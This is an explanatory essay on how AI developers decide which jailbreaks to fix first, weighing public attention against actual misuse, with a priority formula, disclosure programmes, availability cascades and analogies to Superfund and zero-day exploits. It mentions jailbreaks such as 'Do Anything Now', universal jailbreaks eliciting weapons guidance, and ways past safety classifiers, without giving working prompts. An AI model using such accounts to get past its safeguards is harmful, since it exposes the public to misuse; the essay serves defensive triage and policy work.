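# Visibility bias in choosing which AI jailbreaks to fix first

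## How developers learn of jailbreaks and decide what to fix

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse requests for things like working malware or help with a biological weapon, but people keep finding ways of asking that get an answer. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Developers therefore have a queue of known jailbreaks and have to triage them, or decide in which order to investigate and fix them.

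Developers deciding which jailbreaks to fix first can make the mistake of visibility bias, which is ranking jailbreaks by how noticeable they are when that differs from how much harm a fix would prevent. A company can easily overlook a technique that a criminal group keeps secret while it responds to an embarrassing screenshot with millions of views. People who work on AI security disagree about whether public attention misleads developers in this way or is generally a decent guide to misuse.

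A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across many different prohibited requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives an early example of a universal jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", a block of text from ChatGPT's first months that users could add to almost any question, whether about hacking, chemical weapons or sex. Definitions of "universal" vary. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, calls a technique universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that meets this definition may work in only that field. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that a search using this definition found hundreds of universal jailbreaks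 in two of four leading models and none in the other two.

Much of the defence against jailbreaks now relies on safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifier but only for requests within that margin. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor, and at the end of June 2026 it put every reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model it had released that month, in this group. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the distinction is sound, because developers can't infer much about how much harm a jailbreak can do from the fact that it works.

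### The repairs

The quickest repair is to block a phrase. OpenAI includes blocklists among its guardrails in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). A blocklist entry is the clearest example of a narrow fix, which stops only one prompt or wording, so an attacker who rewords the prompt may get through. A class-level fix stops the whole family of attacks that the prompt belongs to.

Retraining a classifier can block a wider range of attacks, depending on the examples the developer trains it on. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also said that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A developer can also retrain the model itself to refuse. This takes more work because the change may affect unrelated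 answers and the developer has to test the model again.

Other fixes restrict users rather than change the model. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may respond to a serious violation by disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. A ban stops one attacker, but the technique still works for everyone else. Developers can also restrict access more broadly. CNAS describes options ranging from admitting only users with a verified identity to cutting off the public altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US government order.

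Developers often make these repairs in stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, describes response teams that first contain an incident and investigate its cause, scope and impact. Longer-term work on the root cause follows. Developers can therefore make a narrow fix for a jailbreak in the first stage and fix the whole class much later.

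### How a jailbreak reaches the developer

Some jailbreaks are never made public. Developers attack their own models before and after release, a practice known as red-teaming, and hire outsiders to do the same. OpenAI uses both people and automated systems for this and keeps a standing network of outside experts, according to its submission to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Government bodies also test models. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The public may learn of such a result from the documents released with a model, but does not normally learn the technique.

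Private reports from independent researchers are harder to see and, at many companies, harder to make. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, but they give specifics. Both companies run reward programmes for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and these require a non-disclosure agreement that covers the findings even after a fix. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but is open to anyone, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security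 flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply.

Only the developer holds the usage logs. Automated monitors flag suspicious conversations as they happen, and staff can search old ones for newly recognised patterns. Anthropic's red team studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were a subset of the accounts it banned, chosen because their records had enough detail to classify what the users had done, and the public saw only aggregate results. Even the developer's monitoring has gaps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which deals mostly with misbehaviour by the models themselves, describes monitoring across "most" deployment settings.

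Developers learn of some jailbreaks through social media and the press, the two routes that anyone can watch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many finders who reject a non-disclosure agreement publish on X instead. The developer then learns of the jailbreak at the same time as potential attackers. OpenAI lists the press among its detection channels, along with automated monitoring, staff, user reports, regulators and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Press coverage can also come long after the developer knew. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal account of ChatGPT users who got past the safeguards and obtained details about biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI had already identified the misuse and suspended the accounts.

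Outsiders therefore see the jailbreaks that someone chose to publicise, plus scattered summaries of the rest. The developer sees much more, but with one serious gap. It doesn't learn of an undisclosed attack, one known only to the people using it, until a monitor catches it or someone reveals it.

### Four quantities behind "going viral"

Calling a jailbreak "viral" can mean several things that need separate names. Public attention is how much people share, view and report on the jailbreak, which doesn't directly measure how much they use it. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain or find the technique. CNAS calls this "diffusion" and grades it from a technique confined to a single sophisticated team, through one known to groups that share methods, to a prompt that anyone can copy. A technique may also be so easy to discover that Anthropic treats it as already public, even if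 nobody has written about it.

Prevalence is how often people use a jailbreak for any reason. Malicious prevalence is how often they use it with harmful intent, which excludes use by people who are curious or bored and by researchers checking whether the jailbreak still works.

Suppose a user posts a screenshot of a chatbot writing obscene verse about a politician, together with the prompt that produced it. Five million people see the post and so have the technique. Over the next week they run it 40,000 times, 200 of them with the aim of harassing a real person. If the user had cropped out the prompt, the post might have drawn about as much public attention, but the technique would have been far less discoverable. Fifty members of a closed criminal forum, meanwhile, have bought a way of getting ransomware code out of the same model. They run it 300 times that week, always with harmful intent,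 and nobody else has heard of it. The verse technique is far ahead on attention, discoverability and prevalence, but the forum's technique is ahead on malicious prevalence, with 300 malicious uses to 200.

### What a priority order should track

Malicious prevalence alone does not settle the order either, because an attempt may fail, or succeed and do little damage. Engineers' time is what limits the developer, so the sensible target is the harm a fix would prevent for each unit of work it takes:

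$$\text{priority} = \frac{m \times s \times h \times t \times f}{w}$$

- *m* is the number of malicious attempts per week.
- *s* is the success rate, the share of those attempts that get what the attacker wanted.
- *h* is the harm per success. It should count only capability gain (also called uplift), meaning what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.
- *t* is the time left exposed, in weeks: how long the jailbreak would go on working if the developer left it alone.
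- *f* is the share of attacks the fix stops, after attackers have tried rewording their prompts.
- *w* is the work the fix takes, here in engineer-days.

In the invented case, the verse prompt is tried 200 times a week, succeeds nine times in ten, does one dollar of harm each time it succeeds and stays usable for ten weeks. A day's work on a blocklist would stop half the attempts, so its priority is 200 × 0.9 × 1 × 10 × 0.5, or 900 dollars of harm prevented per day of work. The forum's members try the ransomware technique 300 times a week. It succeeds four times in ten, does 500 dollars of harm each time and also lasts ten weeks. Retraining a classifier would take twenty days and stop 60% of attempts, preventing 18,000 dollars of harm per day of work, so the ransomware technique should be fixed first. But if the forum's members tried it only five times a week, its figure would fall to 300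 dollars and the verse prompt should be fixed first. The right order can depend entirely on how often a hidden technique is used, which outsiders cannot check.

The formula can also mislead when it averages across different kinds of attacker. Of 100 malicious attempts, 95 might come from people pasting a prompt they saw online and five from a capable actor, meaning a state, criminal group or other attacker with the skill and money to find or buy its own jailbreaks. A narrow fix might stop all 95 and none of the five. If those five would have caused nearly all the harm, the fix stops 95% of attacks but prevents almost none of the harm. A developer should work out the formula's top line separately for each kind of attacker and then add the results.

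The success rate is the easiest term for a developer to observe, since staff who have the technique can run it repeatedly and count how often it works, though skilled attackers may do better than the staff. The developer can also estimate its own workload, *w*, fairly well, though there is disagreement about how much work fixes require. Google maintains that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across disciplines, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of them from a few examples. The term *w* also does not include the burden on legitimate users whose requests the new safeguard blocks. A fuller formula would subtract that burden from the harm prevented.

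Developers can see only some malicious attempts. Logs record what users typed, but automated systems can miss intent, so OpenAI has people review flagged activity. Attempts that trip no monitor are not counted, so the known figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate. Developers can measure the share of attacks a fix stops against the variants they have collected, as with Anthropic's figure of 99%, but they have to guess at the variants attackers will write next. How long a model is left exposed depends partly on the developer's plans for it and partly on when somebody else discovers the jailbreak.

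The harm from each successful use of a jailbreak is the hardest quantity for developers to observe, because the damage happens outside their systems and often later. They can compare the jailbroken model's output with what weaker models and ordinary tools already provide. This comparison helps them estimate how much capability attackers gain, but not what attackers would do with it.

Because so many terms are uncertain, developers rely on judgement. OpenAI has an incident plan for determining severity, but its governance framework does not set out the criteria. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the industry had no agreed standard for which findings to treat as most urgent, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since tried to narrow that gap with a draft severity scale, as Kumari reported in *Explained*. Public attention is easy to measure and immediately available, which makes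 it a tempting substitute for the missing terms. Critics argue that following it diverts limited resources to embarrassing but nearly harmless jailbreaks, produces narrow fixes, and neglects the attacks that capable actors keep secret. Defenders argue that how widely a jailbreak circulates is the best available sign of how much people actually misuse it.

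## The case against fixing whatever draws attention

The critics' argument has four premises. The first is that the attention a jailbreak gets depends on things other than how harmful it is. People share jailbreaks whose results are funny or shocking and easy to take in at a glance. An obscene verse about a politician fits in a screenshot, but code that attacks obscure factory software doesn't, and most people couldn't tell whether the code worked. Responsible finders also black out the dangerous parts of an answer before posting it, so posts about the most serious jailbreaks may be the dullest.

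The second premise is that pressure to be seen acting leads to quick, narrow fixes. A company facing questions from reporters wants to announce that the prompt no longer works, and a blocklist lets it do so within a day. Anyone who tests the published prompt will see a refusal, so from outside the narrow fix looks the same as one that covers the whole class of jailbreaks. Then somebody rewords the prompt, the new version spreads, and the company blocks that too.

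This pattern, known as "whack-a-mole", can arise without any publicity. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes work in which Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell predict a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" in defending against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that a model processes. They attribute the problem to models confusing their own text with text from elsewhere. Critics of fixing whatever draws attention therefore have to show that publicity makes narrow fixes more common.

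The third premise is that skilled staff are scarce, so one fix delays another. Suppose one engineer, working a five-day week, must fix both the obscene verse and the ransomware code from the invented example. If she starts with the verse, the ransomware fix arrives one working day later. The ransomware technique does 60,000 dollars of harm a week and the fix would stop 60% of it, so the delay costs 7,200 dollars. If she starts with the ransomware, the verse prompt stays open for four more weeks, at a total cost of 360 dollars.

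The last premise is that capable actors have reason to keep their jailbreaks secret. A criminal group that has paid for a working jailbreak will probably lose it once the developer finds out, so the group tells nobody and the attack never enters the queue. This complicates the point about delay, because work on a viral jailbreak can't delay the repair of an attack the developer doesn't know about. It can still delay the search for one if the people who would have gone through old logs spend their week on the viral jailbreak instead.

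### What each premise supports

Some of the critics' conclusions need only one of these premises. If jailbreaks draw attention for reasons other than harm, a developer shouldn't treat a jailbreak's view count as a severity rating. If publicity leads to narrow fixes, the developer should test its hurried repairs against reworded prompts. This would matter even more if attention were a perfect guide to harm, because the hurried repairs would then be the important ones. If capable actors keep quiet, the developer should pay people to look for attacks that nobody has reported. Scarce staff time alone shows only that a developer has to prioritize, which nobody disputes.

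The argument that fixing publicized jailbreaks first leaves people less safe assumes that these are the wrong ones to prioritize, and that staff time is short enough that fixing them delays more important work. With unlimited engineers, a developer could fix every embarrassing jailbreak, and the main cost would be money.

Critics' full argument is that fixing whatever draws attention helps the most dangerous attackers, because the developer spends scarce time on shallow repairs to nearly harmless jailbreaks while the worst attacks remain unknown and unfixed. This argument requires all four of its premises to be true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, independently of the others, should give the full argument only a 41% chance of being right. The critics' smaller conclusions are much better supported.

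### Who makes the argument

The people who make this case each tend to accept one or two of its premises, and most have a stake in it.

Firms that sell jailbreak testing stress the jailbreaks that don't make headlines. Hall (2026) wrote *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* for 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner that checks models against its catalogue. The eleven in the title are catalogued jailbreaks that worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day. Hall argues that the dozens of jailbreaks that work without drawing attention are a better measure of a model than the one that goes viral. Customers who believe this have more reason to buy 0DIN's scanner. Hall also counts the jailbreaks without comparing their severity, so his count can't show that the eleven were more harmful than the famous one. He writes that the viral jailbreak deserved the attention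 it got.

Developers object to being judged on a single finding. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the company said in a statement that Willison reproduces that officials had described only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the jailbreak had shown. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but its comparison with GPT-5.5 is still useful because it addresses how much capability the jailbreak adds, and others with access to both models could check it.

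Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, gave Anthropic some outside support. Anthropic showed her the White House's report on the jailbreak and, by her account, did not pay her for her opinion. She concluded that the prompts were ordinary requests to repair faulty code, and that Anthropic could not stop the model from answering them without making it worse at fixing bugs. The four premises leave out this harm. A fix made under pressure can take a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems, even if it delays no other repair.

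Other security researchers doubt that jailbreaks deserve so much attention. Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, argues that real attackers take the easiest route, which is often to download an open model and remove its safeguards. His firm, Blue41, sells AI-security services that go beyond filtering prompts. If he is right, attention is misdirected, but capable attackers may also have fewer secret jailbreaks than critics fear, which weakens the premise about silent attackers. How much these attackers need jailbreaks depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

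CNAS, which sells neither models nor tests, takes the most limited position. It expects more jailbreaks to make headlines and wants the US government to respond according to the degree of risk. This assumes only that the attention a jailbreak gets may not match the risk it poses.

### How repetition makes a risk look larger

Work on risk regulation offers a general explanation for why the risks that get the most attention are not always the most dangerous. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, describe how people overestimate the risk of dying from rare causes such as botulism or lightning and underestimate common ones such as stroke and heart disease. This pattern fits the heuristic, since a death by lightning is more likely to make the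 news than a death from stroke.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how this shortcut can affect a whole society through two processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt the belief that others seem to hold, which gives the next person more reason to adopt it. In a reputational cascade, people go along with the apparent majority to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. The two usually reinforce each other, often after a striking event. They called the combination an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible the more often people repeat it.

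A jailbreak could set off a cascade in the same way. Someone posts a screenshot, and commentators who can't test the technique judge it serious because so many others are alarmed. Their posts then look like further evidence, although nobody has tested anything new. An official who has doubts keeps quiet for fear of seeming complacent. Kuran and Sunstein stress that it can be rational for people with little information of their own to rely on other people's signals.

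Unlike the public, the developer has the logs and can run the prompt itself. Kuran and Sunstein note that people with enough private information may resist an informational cascade, so public alarm alone shouldn't mislead a competent triage team. But staff who know that a jailbreak is minor may still fix it first to protect the company's reputation, because customers and regulators think it is serious. Better evidence about severity would relieve this pressure only if the public believed it. Kuran and Sunstein proposed remedies for both mistaken beliefs and public pressure in government, including an accessible database of scientific findings about risks and more insulation for civil servants from mass demands.

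They also thought that publicity often does good, since it can force debate about a problem that people have neglected for years. This is plausibly true of jailbreaks, because someone who reports one privately and gets only an automated reply, as happened with SpaceXAI, might reasonably decide that only a public post would get a response.

### The hazardous-waste study

Economists have used Superfund, the US government's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, to test whether officials who set priorities for a living make these mistakes. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, collected original data on the cleanup of 130 sites and asked how far efficiency, biased perceptions of risk and politics explained regulators' decisions. They examined the target risk level that regulators chose for each site and the cost per case of cancer averted. They analysed the costs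 with quantile regressions. While an ordinary regression estimates a factor's average effect, a quantile regression can show whether the factor matters more among, say, the most wasteful cleanups than among the rest.

The target levels of risk depended largely on political factors and biased perceptions. The regulators' choices were consistent with the availability heuristic and with anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial figure. The regulators also failed to distinguish between risks to people living near a site and risks to people who might be exposed to it one day. Politics also influenced the cost per averted cancer case, most of all in the least efficient cleanups. Taylor, in *Hazardous Decisions*, quotes the paper's judgement that most of the significant influences did not fit the pattern of efficient risk management.

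The two economists also worked out what the cleanups achieved for the money, in Hamilton and Viscusi (1999), *How costly is "clean"?*, and in a book. For the book they built a database of 150 sites whose remedies the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had selected in 1991 or 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate*. The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* reports that people were living on only 14 of the 150 sites, and that 101 of the 145 cleanups that averted any cancer cost more than 100 million dollars per case averted.

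House buyers, who were spending their own money, put a much lower price on safety. According to a review of the book by the Independent Institute, a US think tank, house prices near Superfund sites in Grand Rapids, Michigan, implied a value of about five million dollars for each life saved. The review's explanation for local groups lobbying for expensive cleanups is that other taxpayers cover most of the bill. People who demand that a company fix a jailbreak are in a similar position, because the company supplies the engineers.

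For the critics, the most useful result is that the biases appeared among professionals. The EPA's staff had risk assessments for these sites and still made biased decisions, so a developer can't assume that having logs will prevent the same problem. But the pattern is only "consistent with" the availability heuristic, which is weaker evidence than showing that news coverage changed particular decisions. The law also caused some of the waste. In 1986 Congress had told the agency to choose permanent cleanups over containment, partly because it suspected the Reagan administration of favouring polluters.

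Political pressure on Superfund led to repairs that were more thorough than the danger warranted, whereas critics of AI developers expect pressure to produce repairs that are too shallow. The hazardous-waste research therefore supports the claim that attention sends effort to the wrong places, but not the claim that it leads to narrow fixes. It also provides no evidence about undisclosed attacks, because it covers only sites that the government already knew about.

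Publicity can also make a jailbreak more dangerous, whereas a television report about buried solvents doesn't make the ground more poisonous. When a post includes a working prompt, everyone who reads it can use the prompt, and some will. The jailbreak may then be more urgent to fix, so a developer that responds to the attention isn't necessarily making a mistake. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was responding to added danger or to attention alone, because they have no equivalent of the EPA's cancer estimates to compare with the order of its fixes.

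### What finders gain from publicity

The supply of viral jailbreaks depends partly on what finders gain from them. Van hamme writes that security researchers take pride in getting past the safeguards and have been delighted by the media attention. A finder who wants an audience has good reason to work on a spectacular jailbreak rather than a technical attack that few readers would understand. Public posts would then be a skewed sample of jailbreaks even if readers judged every post correctly.

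Bounties could instead encourage people to look for serious jailbreaks. 0DIN says it pays according to severity and impact, and developers offer their own bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks. But finders who accept a developer's bounty must keep the jailbreak secret, so they give up public attention. Bounties therefore sort jailbreaks before the public sees them. Some of the most serious go to private programmes, while social media is the only outlet for those that no programme would pay for.

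People who find and publish jailbreaks can also influence what a developer works on. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start a cascade to advance an agenda. Their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. A researcher who wants a dangerous flaw repaired and one who wants followers can use the same methods and put the same pressure on the developer. Hall believes this influence can be very large. He credits a single jailbreak, published by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, with helping to take Fable 5 away from every customer, although CNAS traces the government's order to reports about researchers at Amazon and other companies. Hall is himself a critic of headlines, but his post uses the jailbreak's fame to advertise a scanner.

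### When a viral jailbreak is also dangerous

"Do Anything Now", the universal jailbreak from ChatGPT's first months, challenges the premise that jailbreaks attract attention for reasons other than harm. It was one of the most famous jailbreaks, and a developer that ignored it as a joke would have left its model open to requests about hacking and chemical weapons.

Critics can argue that "Do Anything Now" had enormous reach but gave attackers little new capability. Van hamme, whose references stop in 2024, judged that a successful jailbreak offered little that an attacker couldn't find through search engines, textbooks or online communities. But the gain was small because the model was weak, and Van hamme expected that to change. If the same few paragraphs of text worked on a model that was good at finding flaws in software, they would be just as easy to share and far more dangerous.

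The qualities that made the prompt popular also made it risky. It was universal, so everyone who saw it could try it on a question of their own, which gave them a reason to pass it on. It was also a block of text that anyone could copy without understanding it. The premise is therefore wrong if it means that viral jailbreaks are usually harmless. A weaker version is still true, which is that we can tell very little from the attention a jailbreak gets about how much harm each successful use does.

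The weaker form of the argument is reason enough not to rank jailbreaks by view count, but it doesn't justify dismissing the silly ones. A screenshot shows only one answer, and the technique behind it may work on many other requests. A user who got a chatbot to write an obscene verse may have found a trick that only works for verse, or a universal jailbreak that they happened to try on verse first. The developer can find out by testing the technique on dangerous requests before deciding how soon to fix it.

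## The case for public prevalence as a guide to misuse

Testing a jailbreak on dangerous requests shows a developer what the technique can do, but not how many people are using it to do harm. Those who would use public attention to help fill that gap make five claims. First, developers can't see most successful misuse, but anyone can count how widely a jailbreak circulates. Second, most people who misuse a model copy somebody else's prompt. Third, publishing a jailbreak causes misuse by giving more people access to the technique. Fourth, public jailbreaks are easy to collect and test. Fifth, a company finds it harder to ignore a priority set by outsiders than one it sets itself.

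Circulation here means how far the working technique has spread, including how many sites host it and how many people have saved or adapted it. Views and headlines are only a rough guide to this.

### What monitors miss and what people copy

Monitors are worst at catching the misuse that developers most need to count, because a good jailbreak makes a dangerous conversation look innocent. Suppose attackers make 1,000 malicious attempts and 400 succeed. If the monitor flags 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, staff see 540 failures and 40 successes. They would think the jailbreak works 7% of the time, when it works 40% of the time. Testing the jailbreak themselves would correct that rate but wouldn't reveal the 420 attempts the monitor missed. Public copies of a prompt never pass through the monitor, so its misses don't affect a count of them.

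Developers can reduce the blind spot by checking conversations afterwards. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested ways of repairing safeguards from a few examples, assuming that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, even if it couldn't do so in time to block it. The more misuse a developer catches this way, the less it needs to rely on circulation. Circulation is also harder to defend as a guide if most successful misuse is invisible, because nobody can then easily check whether the two rise and fall together.

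The claim about copying is plausible, but copying isn't always public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can get help with weapons and plan attacks. Trainees who learn a method from an instructor are copying, as defenders of the claim would predict, but their copying wouldn't appear in a count of public posts.

Developers can still learn something from public techniques about attacks they haven't seen. FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks combined simple methods that were already public, so an attacker may well build a new jailbreak from public parts too. Peng and colleagues write that watching for new jailbreaks, as their own approach requires, helps most if the people who find them mostly mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. If capable actors work quite differently, a developer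 could follow every public post and learn little about them.

### Software attacks before and after disclosure

The best measurement of how publicly disclosing a flaw affects attacks comes from ordinary software. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study, first presented in 2012, of attacks that exploit flaws nobody has publicly disclosed. The study used records from 11 million computers around the world. These were machines in everyday use rather than decoys, and they belonged to customers of the security company Symantec who had agreed to share their data.

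The difficulty was that nobody had recognised these attacks when they happened, so the two researchers had to work backwards:

- They took a public catalogue of disclosed flaws in Windows software and looked up which named viruses and worms exploited each one.
- They searched Symantec's antivirus records, which held 225 million detections from December 2009 to August 2011, for the files behind those names, and noted each file's digital fingerprint.
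- They looked for the same fingerprints in a second archive, which covered about 300 million files that users had downloaded since February 2008, including files that nobody knew to be malicious at the time.
- If somebody had downloaded one of the files before the flaw became public, they counted a zero-day attack.

A study of 11 million machines found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Nobody had previously reported a zero-day attack on 11 of them. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the machines.

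After zero-day vulnerabilities were disclosed, the number of attacks using them at least doubled. It grew hundreds or thousands of times in most cases and 100,000 times in some, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*. The number of distinct malicious files also rose, with 183 to 85,000 more appearing each day. Attackers can produce new files by repackaging old ones, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this could explain so large an increase and thought it more likely that other criminals were reusing exploits that had already worked. People who favor using public prevalence as a guide to misuse would expect this reuse.

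The direction of this change is more trustworthy than its size. Antivirus software can't recognise an exploit until it has a signature for it, so the researchers had to count downloads before disclosure and detections afterwards, and some of the jump may come from the change of measure. The software may also have stopped the attacks it detected, so 100,000 times as many attacks needn't mean 100,000 times as much damage. The starting numbers were also tiny, and an attack that grows a thousandfold from ten machines still reaches only 10,000.

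The study also had no comparison group. Security companies may discover and disclose a flaw because attacks on it are already increasing, and then some of the rise would have happened anyway. But few people in the long dispute over disclosure deny that publication increases attacks. Supporters of immediate disclosure rely on this increase to give software companies a reason to fix flaws quickly.

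### Whether the finding carries over to jailbreaks

A jailbreak could spread faster than a software exploit because it needs no exploit code. When someone discloses a software flaw, an attacker may still have to write a program to exploit it. Bilge and Dumitras looked at flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers went on to exploit. Excluding zero-days, they saw the first exploits within 30 days of disclosure in 42% of cases. A reader can use a published jailbreak prompt within a minute.

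A public jailbreak could stop working sooner than a software exploit. A software flaw remains dangerous until every affected computer's owner has installed the patch, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for all users at once. A surge in attacks that lasts months or years with a software flaw might therefore last days with a jailbreak, provided the fix also blocks reworded versions of the prompt. This advantage doesn't apply to models that people have downloaded, because the developer can't update those copies. One company's fix also doesn't protect another company's model if the same prompt works on both.

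The most important difference between exploits and jailbreaks is who copies them. Someone who runs an exploit against other people's computers is nearly always attacking them, but someone who pastes in a jailbreak may just want to see if it works. Use of a jailbreak could therefore rise a thousandfold while malicious use rises much less. Some of the malicious users will also have switched from another jailbreak. If 300 people use a newly published prompt to write ransomware, and 250 of them could already do so with an older prompt that still works, publication has added 50 attackers.

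The software study is therefore good evidence that publishing a working jailbreak increases malicious use, but a developer shouldn't use the study's multipliers to estimate the size of that increase. The developer would have to measure it in its own logs, which miss some misuse.

### Attention that causes use and attention that reflects it

If someone posts a working prompt, the attention it gets leads people to use it. If a newspaper reports, without printing the prompt, that criminals have been trading a technique for months, the attention reflects use that was already happening. A funny screenshot with the prompt cropped out may neither lead to use nor reflect it. All three could get the same number of views, but they call for different responses.

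When public attention causes people to use a jailbreak, the developer should act before the number of uses looks alarming. Most copying may happen in the first few days, so a developer that waits for its logs to show a lot of misuse may miss its best chance to prevent it. Circulation is an especially valuable warning here because it comes before the misuse. The developer can also try to slow the spread, for example by asking the person who posted the prompt to take it down until a fix is ready.

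When public attention to a jailbreak only reflects existing use, a news story changes what the developer knows but not how dangerous the jailbreak is. The fix may still be urgent, but a week's delay would do no more harm after the story than before it. The developer should raise its estimate of how often people misuse the technique and move it up the queue accordingly. It should also search old logs for earlier users, who may already have done harm.

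Suppose a posted prompt leads to 400 malicious uses in its first week, and the number halves every week after that. Members of a closed forum use another technique a steady 300 times a week. Each use does the same harm, each fix takes the same work, and the developer can release one fix now and the other in a week. The developer should fix the posted prompt first, because delaying that fix would allow 400 malicious uses, while delaying the other would allow 300. A ranking by total harm would put the forum's technique first, since it would account for 3,000 uses over ten weeks and the posted prompt for about 800, but the developer should follow that ranking only if it has time to fix just one of them.

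A developer can often tell whether a post reflects an existing problem or created a new one by checking whether it contains the prompt and when use began to rise. Heavy use before the post suggests that the problem already existed, while a sudden increase just afterwards suggests that the post caused it. A single story can both reflect existing use and cause more, because a report about a secret technique may send other people looking for it.

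Peng and colleagues point out that rapid repairs suit cases where each failure does little harm, because the developer can fix the weakness before the damage adds up. If a single answer could cause a disaster, a repair even an hour after publication may come too late. They also ask whether people tend to use a jailbreak for something minor, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous. If so, a silly viral post could give the developer valuable warning.

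### Cheap to test and hard to ignore

Developers can obtain a public jailbreak with almost no effort and start testing it immediately. Peng and colleagues, for example, built their tests with an open toolkit that implements six published attack methods. Publication also alerts every developer at once. Private reporting may not, because it is unclear, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, whether someone who has signed one company's non-disclosure agreement may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

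This is a fair reason to fix public jailbreaks early, but a developer that always chose the easiest repair might never get to the harder ones.

The claim about outside pressure depends on how far we can trust companies to grade their own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers often use unpublished criteria, which differ so much that one company may give its top rating to a jailbreak that another considers minor. They also argue that companies have reasons to grade too low. A company that advertises how well its model held up against testers will be reluctant to admit to a universal jailbreak, and a written record of a risk could help someone sue the company for negligence. FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, finds that developers dispute its severity ratings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

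Public interest has sometimes corrected bad official decisions about software. In *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026) measured the popularity of software flaws on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by counting the different users who had created, bookmarked or copied a project about exploiting each flaw. One flaw scored 166 even though the official catalogue had rejected it as invalid. A few days after they noticed this, someone leaked chat logs in which members of the Black Basta ransomware group had mentioned the flaw, and the catalogue reinstated it. In another case, a company obtained the authority to catalogue flaws, then rejected one that affected it. The catalogue later published that flaw too. These are hand-picked successes, but they show that a popularity count can catch mistakes that an official process has missed.

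However, outside pressure isn't necessarily strongest where the danger is greatest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's unusually open reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension rather than to the severity of the risk. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks stayed closed. Pressure therefore improved how the company handled reports, as defenders would hope, but only in the field that had made the news.

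Public circulation is only one source of pressure on companies to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to grade jailbreaks and publish statistics on how quickly each company fixes them. Companies would also find those grades hard to ignore, and the grades would measure severity directly.

### When the fix itself draws attention

Critics can object that the evidence for prioritizing widely discussed jailbreaks is circular. A company fixes a jailbreak because people are talking about it, its announcement of the fix makes the news, and the extra coverage seems to confirm that the jailbreak was important. If the company later reviews its decisions, fixing each viral jailbreak will look like a good choice.

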